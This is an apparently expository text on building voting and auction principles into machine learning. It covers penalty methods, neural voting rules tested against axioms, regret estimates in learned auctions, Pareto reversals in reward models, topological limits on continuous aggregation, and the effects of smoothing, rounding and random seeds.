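|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6.40 |
| Hard constraint | 0.75 | 4 | 0 | 6.34 |
| Linear penalty, weight 0.03 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6.40 |
| Linear penalty, weight 0.04 | 0.75 | 4 | 0 | 6.34 |
| Quadratic penalty, weight 0.01 | 0.945 | 2.44 | 1.56 | 6.39 |
| Quadratic penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.770 | 3.84 | 0.16 | 6.34 |

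The quadratic penalty always leaves a shortfall, because the square of a small shortfall is almost zero. Raising the weight tenfold cuts the shortfall to a tenth but never eliminates it. Many developers therefore combine the linear and quadratic penalties in the augmented Lagrangian method. After each round of training, they raise the linear weight by twice the quadratic weight times the remaining shortfall. In the example, with a quadratic weight of 0.01, the first round raises the linear weight from 0 to 2 × 0.01 × 1.56, or 0.031, and the second round reaches the floor exactly. With a neural network, the method usually only comes close to the floor.

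Some principles are impossible to satisfy. Suppose the designer requires at least 7 points for everyone. The maximin lottery gives everyone 6.27, and no lottery gives the worst-off person more, so a hard constraint yields no answer. A penalty still yields an answer, but nobody will notice that it falls short unless they check. This is normal with voting axioms, because Arrow's theorem rules out satisfying all of his conditions on every profile.

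### Rights as constraints and rights as goals

Philosophers have a similar dispute about rights. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", under which the goal is to minimise the total number of violations. On that view, officials could punish an innocent person to calm a mob that would otherwise violate the rights of many more people. Nozick objected that this uses the innocent person as a mere means.

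Amartya Sen replied in 1982 that people should sometimes violate a lesser right to protect a greater one. In Sen's example, a gang plans to beat up a shopkeeper, Ali. A friend could warn Ali in time, but only by breaking into someone else's room to find out where Ali has gone. A strict constraint against breaking in forbids the rescue. Sen proposed including the fulfilment and violation of rights among the goals by which we judge outcomes, so that preventing the beating can outweigh the break-in.

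A hard constraint behaves like Nozick's rights and a penalty like Sen's. On a single profile the two can coincide, since any linear penalty above the shadow price gives the same lottery as the constraint. But they can give different lotteries when the stakes change. Suppose the 55 now value A at 20 instead of 10. The hard constraint still gives A a probability of 0.75. But average utility now rises by 5.75 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, so the shadow price of the floor is 5.75/8, or 0.72. A linear penalty with a weight of 0.1, which was more than enough before, no longer has any effect, and the 45 are back to 2 points. Someone who agrees with Sen might accept this if the majority's gain is important enough. Nozick would object, because on his view a right should not give way whenever others have enough to gain.

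The match is imperfect because Nozick's constraints limit what people do to each other, while the floor limits the result, and Nozick denied that the state should guarantee anyone a share of the benefits. Nozick also left open whether a right could give way to prevent a catastrophe. Still, the comparison shows a danger in penalties that average over many cases, as most training does. Such a penalty allows more violations against one group if that means fewer elsewhere, which is what Nozick objected to. A designer who uses one should at least compare its weight with the shadow price and be willing to defend the trade-off it implies.

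### Turning voting axioms into penalties

A floor concerns one profile at a time. Most voting axioms compare what a rule does on different profiles, so they are harder to write as constraints. Levin Hornischer and Zoi Terzopoulou turned them into losses in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*. Their networks give each option a probability and elect every option whose probability is above 0.5. Each loss is zero when the network satisfies the axiom on the profile at hand:

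- For anonymity, they shuffle the voters several times and measure how far the network's probabilities move.
- If there is a Condorcet winner, the loss is the distance between the network's output and a certain win for that option alone. Otherwise it is zero.
- For the Pareto condition, they look for pairs in which every voter prefers one option to the other, and add up the probabilities that the network gives to the worse options.
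- For independence, they pick two options at random and reshuffle everyone's ranking without changing the order of those two. The loss is how far the network's probabilities for the two options move.
- A further term applies when no option reaches 0.5. Without it, a network could satisfy most of the axioms by electing nobody.

In the 55–45 example, the Pareto term is simply the probability of C, and the Condorcet term pulls the network towards A.

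They tested three architectures. A multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network, reads the ballots as one long list of numbers. A convolutional network, a design mostly used for images, reads the profile as a grid with one column per voter. The third, a word embedding classifier, treats each ranking as a word, converts it into a list of numbers and averages these lists over all voters. Like the pooled networks of Anil and Bao, it satisfies anonymity by design.

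In the first experiment, the networks learned to copy plurality, Borda and Copeland from artificial elections with up to 77 voters and seven options. They often picked the right winners but still violated axioms those rules satisfy. For example, the embedding network that copied plurality was wrong on 4.6% of profiles but violated neutrality on 19.5%. The perceptrons and convolutional networks also violated anonymity. No network violated the Pareto condition, and one elected the Condorcet winner more often than the rule it was copying (79.75% of cases versus 73.25%).

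The neutrality failure rate of 19.5% is higher than the 4.6% error rate partly because the neutrality test is stricter. To pass it on a profile, a network had to give consistent answers on 50 versions with the options relabelled, while the accuracy test used only one version. If errors occurred independently at a rate of 4.6%, about 90% of profiles would have at least one error among their 50 versions. Only 19.5% failed, so the errors must cluster in certain profiles, presumably close elections. But people are most likely to question whether the rule treated the candidates alike when an election is close.

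In the second experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried to teach anonymity and neutrality by example. They added copies of the training elections with the voters or options relabelled, and with the winners relabelled to match. This did not reliably improve neutrality or anonymity compared with adding the same number of new elections. It did save data, because the perceptron and the embedding network were almost as accurate with 10% new elections and 90% relabelled copies as with only new elections.

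In the third experiment, the networks had no rule to copy and trained only on the axiom losses, with up to 55 voters and five options. The perceptron and the convolutional network used all five losses, while the embedding network used only the Condorcet, Pareto and no-winner terms. No network used a loss for neutrality, but averaging the network's results over all 120 relabellings of five options made some versions neutral. The table shows the percentage of test profiles, drawn with all rankings equally likely, on which each rule satisfied each axiom.

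| Rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Pareto | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100 | 100 | 80.2 | 100 | 28.5 |
| Borda | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 100 | 37.2 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 |
| Perceptron | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 39.5 |
| Convolutional network | 85.2 | 67.2 | 92.0 | 100 | 39.5 |
| Embedding network | 100 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 100 | 41.8 |
| Embedding network, averaged | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 41.2 |

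In the anonymity column, a penalty can be compared directly with an architectural constraint. The perceptron and the convolutional network were trained with a penalty for violating anonymity but still violated it on 15–22% of profiles. The embedding network couldn't violate it, and had the best overall results with fewer terms in its loss. Averaging over relabellings of the options also made neutrality violations impossible, but ten options would need more than 3.6 million relabellings. With 55 voters, the researchers could only sample the possible voter orders.

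The averaged embedding network scored 87.6% across the five axioms, ahead of Borda and plurality but slightly behind Stable Voting, a recent rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists. When the researchers repeated the test five times, the network beat Stable Voting by 88.5% to 88.1%. On three other kinds of artificial electorate, it beat Stable Voting on one and trailed it on two. The network picked different winners from each known rule in the comparison at least 9% of the time, so it had not just rediscovered one of them.

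An average over axioms hides trade-offs, since a network can offset missed Condorcet winners by satisfying independence more often. The researchers kept training one embedding network for up to 60,000 more steps. It then elected every Condorcet winner in the test, up from 97.5%, but its independence score fell from 46% to 32%, even though the last 20,000 steps included a training loss for independence. Deciding which version of the network is better requires judging how much each axiom matters. Armstrong (2021) notes in *Exploring the Relationship Between Social Choice and Machine Learning* that the designer of a similar system decides this before training starts.

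The same approach works for rules that choose by lottery. In *DeepVoting* (2024), Leonardo Matone and colleagues trained perceptrons to give each option a probability of winning, in elections with up to 29 voters and seven options. Hornischer and Terzopoulou report that the network's axiomatic properties improved once the researchers found a suitable way to encode the ballots and adjusted the output.

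### What a clean test is worth

Every rule in the table scores 100 on the Pareto condition. Borda's score follows from a proof. If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, every ballot gives *x* more points, so *y* can't win. For the networks, the score means only that the researchers found no violation in a sample of 400 profiles to which the condition applied.

If a network violates an axiom at rate *r*, the chance of finding no violation in 400 random profiles is (1 − *r*)^400, which stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 0.75%. A test that finds no violation in 400 profiles therefore can't rule out rates below about 0.75% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a city that used the network for 2,000 decisions could see about 15 violations. Dividing 3 by the number of profiles gives approximately the same limit. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 profiles without a violation.

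This calculation assumes that the test detects every violation in the profiles it samples. That is easy for the Pareto condition, but for neutrality the researchers tried only 50 relabellings of each profile. If a network gives an inconsistent answer on 1% of the relabellings of some profile, it still passes all 50 checks about 61% of the time. The independence scores also depend on the number of checks. The researchers built 256 altered profiles for each pair of winner and loser, and a single failure counted against the rule. More checks would have lowered every rule's score.

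### From simulated voters to real elections

The 0.75% limit also assumes that the test profiles resemble those the rule will be used on. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, tested this assumption on elections that choose a committee, using 13 axioms. One protects candidates whom a majority prefers to every outsider. Another, Dummett's condition, requires that if a group of voters is large enough to deserve two seats and all rank the same two candidates on top, both are elected, and likewise for other numbers of seats.

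For each simulated election, Caiata and colleagues checked every possible committee and picked the one that broke the fewest axioms. They then trained perceptrons to predict these committees, using 25,000 elections of 50 voters for every combination of electorate, number of candidates and committee size. They also tested the networks on real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. The table shows how often each rule broke an axiom with seven candidates, averaged over all axioms and committee sizes.

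| Rule | Simulated elections | Real elections |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible committee | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Learned network | 1.7% | 10.2% |
| Borda | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Single transferable vote | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 19.5% | 17.7% |
| Random committee | 23.7% | 30.3% |

On simulated elections, the network violated fewer axioms than any existing rule in the study. On real elections, it violated more than three times as many as Borda, and about five times as many with five or six candidates. Caiata and colleagues say the network generalises well, since it does much better than a random committee, but Borda is the fairer comparison because it needs no training. The percentages are rough because only 22 real profiles had seven candidates, but the network did worse than Borda with every number of candidates.

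The simulations also show that a rule's stated purpose is a poor guide to which axioms it will break in practice. The Chamberlin–Courant rule tries to give as many voters as possible at least one committee member they approve of, and social choice theorists often class it as proportional. Yet it broke Dummett's condition in 30.8% of elections, compared with 4.4% for Borda, which simply picks the candidates with the most points. The single transferable vote never broke the condition, but in 44.2% of elections it failed to elect the committee that majorities preferred.

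Studies calculate such violation rates differently, so the rates should be read with care. Hornischer and Terzopoulou leave out profiles to which an axiom doesn't apply, such as those without a Condorcet winner. Caiata and colleagues include these profiles and count the axiom as satisfied on them. If an axiom applies to a tenth of all profiles and a rule violates it on half of those, the rule's violation rate is 50% by the first method and 5% by the second. The 50% is the relevant number for a minority that the axiom is supposed to protect.

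Overlapping axioms also affect the average. For three of the 13, any committee that breaks the weakest also breaks the other two, so one failure can count three times. Caiata and colleagues therefore trained a second set of networks on six axioms that imply all the others. These networks broke the six axioms at a rate of 6.9%, compared with 2.8% for the networks trained on all 13. The researchers suggest that the simpler axioms give the network useful feedback when it can't satisfy the demanding ones.

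They also searched for better scoring rules, which anyone can check by hand. For elections that choose three of seven candidates, the search changed Borda's evenly spaced scores to 1, 0.77, 0.71, 0.24, 0.16, 0.08 and 0. This reduced violations in simulated elections from 2.2% to 1.8%. A designer who needs to explain the rule to voters could therefore get some of the benefit of optimisation without a neural network.

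### Penalising the gains from lying

Violation rates on random profiles are a poor guide to what happens when people look for weaknesses on purpose, as bidders in an auction do. Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced RegretNet in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) to account for such behavior during training. It uses the two-network design from the first section, with the seller's revenue as the objective.

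RegretNet's architecture enforces the principle that no honest bidder should lose money. The payment network charges each bidder a fraction, between 0 and 1, of what the goods they receive are worth according to their bid. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) explains that an honest bidder therefore can't pay more than the goods are worth to them. Training encourages the other principle, that honesty should be the best strategy, only by penalizing regret, which is the most that a bidder could have gained by lying.

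The training procedure finds that gain with a second optimiser, which starts from a bidder's true values, holds the other bids fixed, and changes the bid step by step in the direction that benefits the bidder. The main optimiser then uses the augmented Lagrangian method to adjust the auction so that revenue rises and the gain from the lies found so far falls. The method's initial weights and how fast they rise control the trade-off between revenue and truthfulness. *Auction learning as a two-player game* (2020) says that earlier work offers no way to compare an auction that earns 1.01 and is truthful to within 0.002 with one that earns 1 and is truthful to within 0.001.

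Regret is hard to measure because it depends on the best possible lie. In the first section's example, a bidder who valued the item at 10 had a regret of almost 4. A search that stopped at a bid of 8 would give an estimate of only 2. Missing the best lie always makes the estimate too low. With ten items and 1,000 possible bids on each, a bidder has 10^30 possible lies, so nobody can try them all.

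*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) checks how much regret published estimates had missed. For each item, it tries 1,000 bids while keeping the bids on the other items honest. It then starts the usual search from the best of these bids, separately and combined. The table shows the results for three bidders and ten items, with each bidder's value for each item drawn at random between 0 and 1.

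| Network | Regret by its original test | Regret by the new search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretNet's own estimate held up, probably because its test started each search from 1,000 random bids, while RegretFormer's used only one. RegretFormer also had the highest revenue, which would normally be the reason to choose it. But that revenue was calculated as if everyone bids honestly, and bidders have little reason to be honest when they can gain so much by lying. You et al. conclude that the network probably earned its extra revenue by sacrificing truthfulness.

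They didn't need a long search to show that ALGnet's original regret estimate was too low. A bidder can choose to lie about only one item, so the true regret is at least the gain from the best single-item lie. That gain was 0.0022, while the original test estimated regret at 0.0016. With five bidders and ten items, the new method took 1.2 hours to find about as much regret as a search from 1,000 random starting points found in 217 hours. It may still underestimate regret, since a better search might find a more profitable lie.

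### What a certificate can prove

A designer needs a proof to rule out all lies. Many neural networks consist of units whose output is linear on either side of a threshold. Such a network divides the possible bids into regions, and its output follows a single linear formula in each region. A solver for mixed-integer programs, which combine continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices, can cover all the regions without trying every bid. It can therefore prove that no lie is better than the best one it has found.

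*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) applied this method to a modified RegretNet. The solver couldn't handle one of RegretNet's smooth functions, so the researchers replaced it with a piecewise linear one. The architecture's guarantee that honest bidders never lose money also made the calculation harder. The researchers could either solve the harder program or replace the guarantee with a penalty, which weakened one principle so that they could check another rigorously.

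In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) obtained exact proofs of truthfulness for single-item auctions. They used the economist Roger Myerson's result that nobody can gain by lying if raising a winning bid never makes it lose and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The solver looks for a counterexample, a set of bids where someone wins but would lose by bidding more. If it proves that there is none, the auction is truthful for every possible set of bids.

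When the solver finds a counterexample, the researchers add it to the training data with a penalty and train again. If that fails, they repair the auction as it runs. The solver finds the highest bid at which the would-be winner could still lose, given the other bids, and the auction raises that person's price to at least that bid. The repaired auction satisfies the principle exactly, even though the network inside it doesn't.

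These guarantees reduce revenue only slightly. Guo and colleagues compared their auctions with an upper bound that truthful auctions generally can't reach. Their auctions earned on average 0.26% less than the bound with two bidders and 0.87% less with five. A version of RegretNet with the same guarantee fell short by 2.7% and 2.8%. A standard second-price auction, in which the seller sets the best minimum price and the winner pays that price or the second-highest bid, whichever is higher, fell short by 4.2% and 2.4%. So with five bidders, RegretNet lost its advantage over the second-price auction once it had to be fully truthful.

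Architectural guarantees can cost more revenue. Guo and colleagues also tested networks whose structure ensures that a higher bid never loses. They do this by restricting how the allocation can respond to other people's bids, and they earned less than the second-price auction. RochetNet is a simpler architecture for a single buyer. It learns a menu of goods and prices and gives the buyer whichever entry is best for them according to their bid, so lying can't get them a better one. An and Du recommend such designs where truthfulness is essential and the auction fits the required structure, since the guarantee depends on that fit.

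The solver that produces the proofs becomes too slow for large networks, so Guo and colleagues had to use very small ones. Their certificate covers any lie by a bidder acting alone, but not two bidders who agree to keep their bids low. It also doesn't cover revenue, which depends on whether real bidders value the item as the training data suggest.

Voting theory already answers some of the questions that one might use a solver to answer. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that any network that meets its conditions has a profile at which a voter can gain by lying. A solver could still find such profiles or measure how much a voter could gain. It could also look for violations of the Pareto condition or a minority's floor, which a network can satisfy on every profile where the floor is feasible.

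## What the model class and smoothing add

The outcome depends on more than the data, the objective and the constraints. Training can only produce functions that the model can represent, and smoothing, rounding and a random starting point affect which function it produces and what decision follows. Because of these choices, the result can violate principles that a more flexible model would satisfy under the same objective.

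### A unanimous preference reversed

When training can set every score freely, the Bradley–Terry loss reproduces the Borda count, which never reverses a unanimous preference. But a reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes scores from features of the text.

Ge and colleagues study the simplest model of this kind, in a setting they call linear social choice. The reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and training adjusts only the weights. Each person's preferences also follow a weighted sum, with that person's own weights. They proved that the best-fitting reward can reverse a unanimous preference. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

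In the following version of their example, answers have two features, length and warmth, both measured relative to a typical answer. Sixty people like length and warmth equally. The other 40 like short answers and don't care about warmth.

| Answer | Length | Warmth | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
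| F′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Every pair among D, E and F splits 60–40, and the loss is lowest when their scores are evenly spaced, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. D and E differ only in length, so a unit of length must be worth 0.27. E also leads F by 0.27, which their difference in length fully accounts for, so warmth gets a weight of zero.

We now add F′ and similar near-copies of D and E, each 0.01 shorter than the original. All 100 people prefer F′ to F, but the model scores F′ below F. The copies barely change the weights, so F′ loses more for being shorter than it gains for being warmer. The model has only two weights, and the large, disputed comparisons almost entirely determine both, while ranking F above F′ adds almost nothing to the loss.

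Ge and colleagues proved that every rule that uses only majority verdicts can violate the Pareto condition in linear social choice. Sometimes no linear reward agrees with all the majorities, so the rule has to reverse one of them without any information about whether it was 51–49 or unanimous.

Their alternative is "leximax Copeland subject to PO" (Pareto optimality), which fills the ranking from the top. First place goes to the answer with the most head-to-head victories among those that some linear reward could rank first without reversing a unanimous preference. Each later place is filled the same way. The resulting ranking satisfies the Pareto condition and matches the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward can do so. The rule requires only the direction of each majority and the unanimous preferences, not complete rankings. Ge and colleagues offer it as a theoretical benchmark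 and do not claim that it trains better chatbots.

The rule also relies on each person's ranking being linear, which guarantees that at least one suitable ranking exists, but real rankings may not be linear. For example, if three answers have lengths 0, 1 and 2 and length is the only feature, no linear reward can rank the middle one first. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, therefore give each answer its own correction and look for the smallest total correction that restores the axioms. A new answer has no correction, so they also developed a version that penalises only the linear part's mistakes. On real data from deliberations, its linear reward had 16% fewer violations than one fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss.

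### Principles as voters

Large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously, so these reversals may matter little for them. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy apply the theory to a case where the voters are principles and unanimity is more common. Some developers write down a few principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, and collect judgements of which answer follows each principle better. If one answer is better by every principle, it should get the higher reward.

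A more flexible reward can still produce Pareto violations. Hollender and Kraiczy studied polynomial rewards, which add terms such as length squared or length times warmth, and proved that for any fixed degree, some set of answers produces a violation. With two principles, one weighted twice as much as the other, eight answers are enough for degree 2 and 14 for degree 3.

The proof starts with two identical answers. It places the others so that a simple linear formula achieves the best possible scores, and uses enough of them that no other polynomial of that degree achieves the same scores. It then separates the identical pair by a tiny step that both principles favour but the formula penalises. The best-fitting polynomial hardly changes, so it ranks the pair in the wrong order.

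Hollender and Kraiczy proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, when the weights have a suitable finite limit. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers. A larger model could handle any one of these examples, but it would fail on another. The theorems don't show how often such cases occur in real data.

### One voter and three answers

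A reversal doesn't require disagreement. The paper's smallest example has a single principle, which gives length a weight of 0.5 and warmth a weight of 1. Answer X has length 1 and warmth 0, Y has 0 for both, and Z has length −0.1 and warmth 0.1. The principle values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so it ranks X over Z over Y.

The reward is again linear, and the squares of its two weights must add up to 1. The table compares the best fit under the Bradley–Terry loss with a reward that uses the principle's weights, scaled to meet this constraint.

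| | Best fit | The principle's own weights, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on length and warmth | 0.998 and 0.055 | 0.447 and 0.894 |
| Scores of X, Y and Z | 0.998, 0 and −0.094 | 0.447, 0 and 0.045 |
| Loss on X over Y | 0.314 | 0.494 |
| Loss on X over Z | 0.289 | 0.512 |
| Loss on Z over Y | 0.741 | 0.671 |
| Total loss | 1.344 | 1.677 |

The best fit ranks Y above Z, although the only voter prefers Z. X differs from the other two mainly in length, so putting nearly all the weight on length reduces the loss on both comparisons that involve X. Y and Z are so close together that no permitted weights could change the loss on their comparison much.

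The limit on the weights causes the reversal. The best fit ranks Z above Y once the square root of the sum of the squared weights can exceed about 4.3. Developers often impose such a limit with a regulariser. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that disagreement among voters can have the same effect without one. When voters disagree about a pair, a wide gap between its scores produces a high loss whichever answer is ahead, so minimising the loss keeps the weights small.

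Comparisons between very different answers and comparisons along common directions therefore have the most influence. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that linear rewards satisfy the Pareto condition if the data have neither imbalance, meaning that all directions of difference between two answers are equally common and all differences have the same length. At least two voters must also have distinct directions. The guarantee then also covers comparisons missing from the data.

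The proof uses symmetry. With such data, each voter's loss depends only on the size of the weights and the angle between the reward's direction and the voter's. If the reward disagreed with a unanimous preference, turning it towards the direction everyone prefers could bring it closer to every voter at once and lower every voter's loss, so it would not be the best fit.

Both conditions matter, and the Pareto condition can still fail when directions are uniform but lengths are unequal. Rescaling all three differences to length 1 in the example with X, Y and Z puts Z only slightly ahead of Y, because two of the three comparisons still point in nearly the same direction.

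Rescaling can easily make the lengths equal. Making the directions uniform may require reweighting or new data, and no finite dataset has the continuous spread of comparisons that the theorem assumes. The theorem also assumes that each principle corresponds to a direction in a fixed set of text features. A different set of features would change what counts as uniform, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether any set offers a meaningful standard.

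The choice of features also determines which answers the model can tell apart. In Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, three answers form a cycle, with each beating the next by two to one. A coarse representation merges two of the answers, which hides the cycle. A richer one separates them and reveals the cycle, but no single score per answer can fit it. The best-fitting model gives all three answers the same score with either representation.

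A designer can test a reward model by editing answers in small ways that every principle favours, such as correcting an error without changing anything else, and counting how often the score falls. These failures occur between nearly identical answers, so random pairs would mostly miss them.

### Continuity as a commitment

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that even with uniform data, the reward can disagree with a majority of voters on some comparisons, but they doubt that this is a fault. Suppose two groups of voters want different directions. To satisfy every majority, the reward must switch entirely from the first group's direction to the second's when the first group's share of the votes falls from 51% to 49%. A designer may prefer a reward that changes gradually.

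Continuity requires that sufficiently small changes in a profile produce only small changes in the result. Gradient-based methods favour it, but it is also a normative commitment because it rules out some ways of treating people.

Chichilnisky (1980), in *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, traced part of the difficulty of combining preferences to the shape of the space they form. Suppose 100 residents want to move a street market, and each names a compass direction. The possible preferences form a circle, or a sphere when there are more dimensions. Chichilnisky proved that no continuous rule can combine such directions into one collective direction while treating everyone alike and returning the shared direction when everyone agrees (unanimity).

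When two groups point in nearly opposite directions, a small turn by one group can reverse the average direction. If 50 residents point north and 50 point one degree east of due south, the average points almost due east. If the second group turns two degrees, to one degree west of due south, the average points almost due west. When the groups are exactly opposed, they cancel out, so there is no average direction.

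Other rules only move the jump, as a proof for two people shows. Suppose a rule has no jump, and let both people start by pointing north. If one turns through a full circle while the other stays still, the collective direction moves continuously and ends where it began, so it makes some whole number *k* of turns. Because the rule treats people alike, the collective direction also makes *k* turns when only the other person turns. If both turn together, it makes 2*k* turns by continuity, since one can gradually deform this movement into one person turning after the other. But unanimity requires exactly one turn, and no whole number *k* satisfies 2*k* = 1.

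*Topological social choice* (Lauwers, 1999) gives rules that each drop one of the requirements. A rule that always returns north violates unanimity. Averaging compass bearings as ordinary numbers breaks continuity and can send the market due south when two people want bearings of 1 and 359 degrees. A third rule shifts weight toward the first of two people as their choices move apart, and gives that person all the weight when the choices are opposite.

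The theorem also applies to linear rewards, because their ranking of answers depends only on the direction of the weights. Fitted rewards can avoid the jump by shrinking. For example, with uniform data and two equal, exactly opposed groups, the best-fitting weights are all zero, so every answer gets the same score. But the size of the weights doesn't affect which answer scores highest, so the behaviour of a chatbot trained only to find that answer can still jump as the weights pass through zero.

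#### Three ways out

One way out is to allow indifference. The residents' rule could return an arrow of any length up to 1, with a short arrow meaning a weak collective preference. The plain average of the arrows is then continuous, anonymous and unanimous, and opposed groups produce an arrow of length zero. This works only if preferences can approach indifference gradually. Lauwers explains that if indifference is an extra answer isolated from the circle, a continuous rule that respects unanimity can never return it.

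Allowing indifference can lead a rule to ignore a preference that every voter shares. Fang (2026) proves a related result for finite lists of options in *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains*. The rankings of three options, with ties allowed but complete indifference excluded, also form a circle. No anonymous and unanimous rule on that circle can guarantee that when voters turn strict preferences into ties, the group's ranking changes only by gaining ties. If complete indifference is allowed, a rule can meet these conditions by tying options until its ranking is a coarser version of every voter's. But in the 55–45 example, this rule ties A, B and C, although all 100 people prefer B to C.

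Another solution is to randomise. If the rule picks one resident at random and follows their direction, everyone has the same influence, unanimous groups get what they want, and the probabilities change smoothly with the profile. But the market still ends up in a single place, so the continuity holds only before the draw.

The designer can also accept jumps. Any rule that chooses one winner from a fixed list must jump somewhere if its result can change at all, as majority rule does when one vote decides an election.

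#### Is continuity worth having?

Lauwers notes that candidates in an ordinary election are simply different from one another, and so are two rankings of them. If no two different rankings count as close, every rule is continuous, so requiring continuity excludes none. In 1987, Baigent made the requirement substantive by asking that closer profiles produce closer results, and found the same conflict with anonymity and unanimity. Huang later questioned whether that demand is rational.

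Lauwers finds continuity more natural when the options form a continuum, such as tax rates or locations. Nobody can then measure preferences exactly, so small errors should not change the result too much. But if a continuous rule on a sphere also satisfies the Pareto condition, exactly one person can get any result they want by choosing what to report, whatever the others report.

On balance, continuity is worth having for scores, budgets and probabilities, where a small change in the result is possible and useful. A lack of continuity is a poor reason to reject a rule that must name one winner. To find where a rule's result jumps, a designer can move one group's ballots in small steps from agreement with another group to complete opposition, recording the result at each step. A jump between two profiles that people would regard as equivalent needs a better justification than a jump at a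 tie.

### The temperature of a smoothed rule

Designers often smooth a rule whose output jumps. For example, the Copeland rule gives an option a full point for each rival it beats head-to-head. A smoothed version could instead give the option σ(*m*/*T*) points against each rival, where *m* is the option's share of the votes minus the rival's share. The temperature *T* sets how gradually the points change with the margin *m*.

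In the 55–45 example, A beats both rivals by 0.10, and B beats C by 1.

| Temperature | Points for A | Points for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.76 | 1.12 | A |
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 1.27 | A |
| 0.2 | 1.24 | 1.37 | B |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.21 | B |

The winner changes at a temperature of about 0.145. Below that, a narrow victory earns much of a full point, similar to Copeland's rule. At high temperatures, the points are nearly proportional to the margins, so the candidates are ranked in the same order as under Borda's rule. Raising the temperature to get smoother gradients therefore also changes the voting rule.

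Chatbot training also has a temperature, which controls how far training moves the chatbot from the pre-trained model to increase reward. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that at a temperature of zero, two reward functions that rank answers in the same order lead to the same optimal behaviour. Above zero, the gaps between scores also matter, so knowing that a loss ranks answers as Borda does isn't enough to determine the optimal behaviour.

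Suppose a chatbot draws each answer with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its Bradley–Terry score divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 1, C has a probability of 12%, as in the 55–45 example. At 0.5 its probability is about 3%, and at 2 it is about 21%. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the temperature, so a published temperature means little without the scale of the scores.

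The designer can check the effect of smoothing by running the system at temperatures from a tenth to ten times the chosen value, alongside the unsmoothed rule. The designer can then list the profiles where the winner changes and count how often the system draws an option that everyone ranks below another.

### Turning a lottery into one winner

Many systems produce probabilities and then select the most probable option. In the 55–45 example, the Nash lottery gives A a probability of 0.495, so this step selects B with certainty and removes the compromise that the objective was chosen to produce. The expected score falls from 6.46 points to 3 for each of the 55 and rises from 6.04 to 10 for each of the 45.

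If one of the 45 joins the 55 and takes on their values, the probability of A rises only to 0.511, but rounding flips the winner from B to A, a jump that does not occur under the lottery. The remaining 44 then get 2 points each instead of 10.

To detect this, the designer can recalculate the objective after rounding. The Nash score is 183.6 for the lottery and 164.0 for B alone. If the options can't be shared and people won't accept a random draw, the designer should compare the options as certain outcomes from the start. Publishing the probabilities with the winner also helps people see how close the decision was.

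### Random seeds

A seed is the number a computer uses to generate its random choices, such as a network's starting weights and the order of the training data. Two seeds can lead to equally good solutions that give different results on new cases.

Suppose a scoring rule gives 2 points for a first place and *s* for a second, and the designer asks only that A lead B by at least 0.05 points per person in the 55–45 example. Every *s* from 0 up to about 0.27 meets this target with zero loss. Gradient descent that starts at *s* = 1 settles near 0.27, while a run that starts at 0.1 stays there. If three of A's 55 supporters then switch to the other group's ranking, the first rule elects B and the second elects A, although both fit the training data equally well.

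Neural networks have many more parameters and therefore more room for such differences. To check for them, the designer can train several networks that differ only in their seeds and record how often they disagree, especially on close profiles. Each network's average accuracy would not reveal these disagreements, because two networks can make the same number of errors on different profiles. The designer should also fix the seed, or a method for combining the networks, before seeing any real ballots, so that no one can choose a seed to get a preferred winner.

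### Simple networks that vote like Borda

Early experiments found a more systematic bias. Burka and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons to copy several voting rules, using up to 3,000 artificial elections with at most five options and 11 voters. According to *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, the networks tended to resemble Borda whichever rule they were trained on. With three options and seven voters, a network trained on plurality winners matched plurality in 86% of elections and Borda in 95%. Adding layers seemed to make little difference.

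When Burka and colleagues trained networks to elect Condorcet winners, the networks were closest to Borda with up to 1,000 examples and closest to Copeland with more. Later work by Anil and Bao also weakens the idea that neural networks have a general bias toward Borda. With enough data, their networks, which ignore the order of the ballots, learned to copy plurality, Kemeny, Copeland and other rules with "compelling accuracy". The bias therefore seems limited to plain networks trained on little data.

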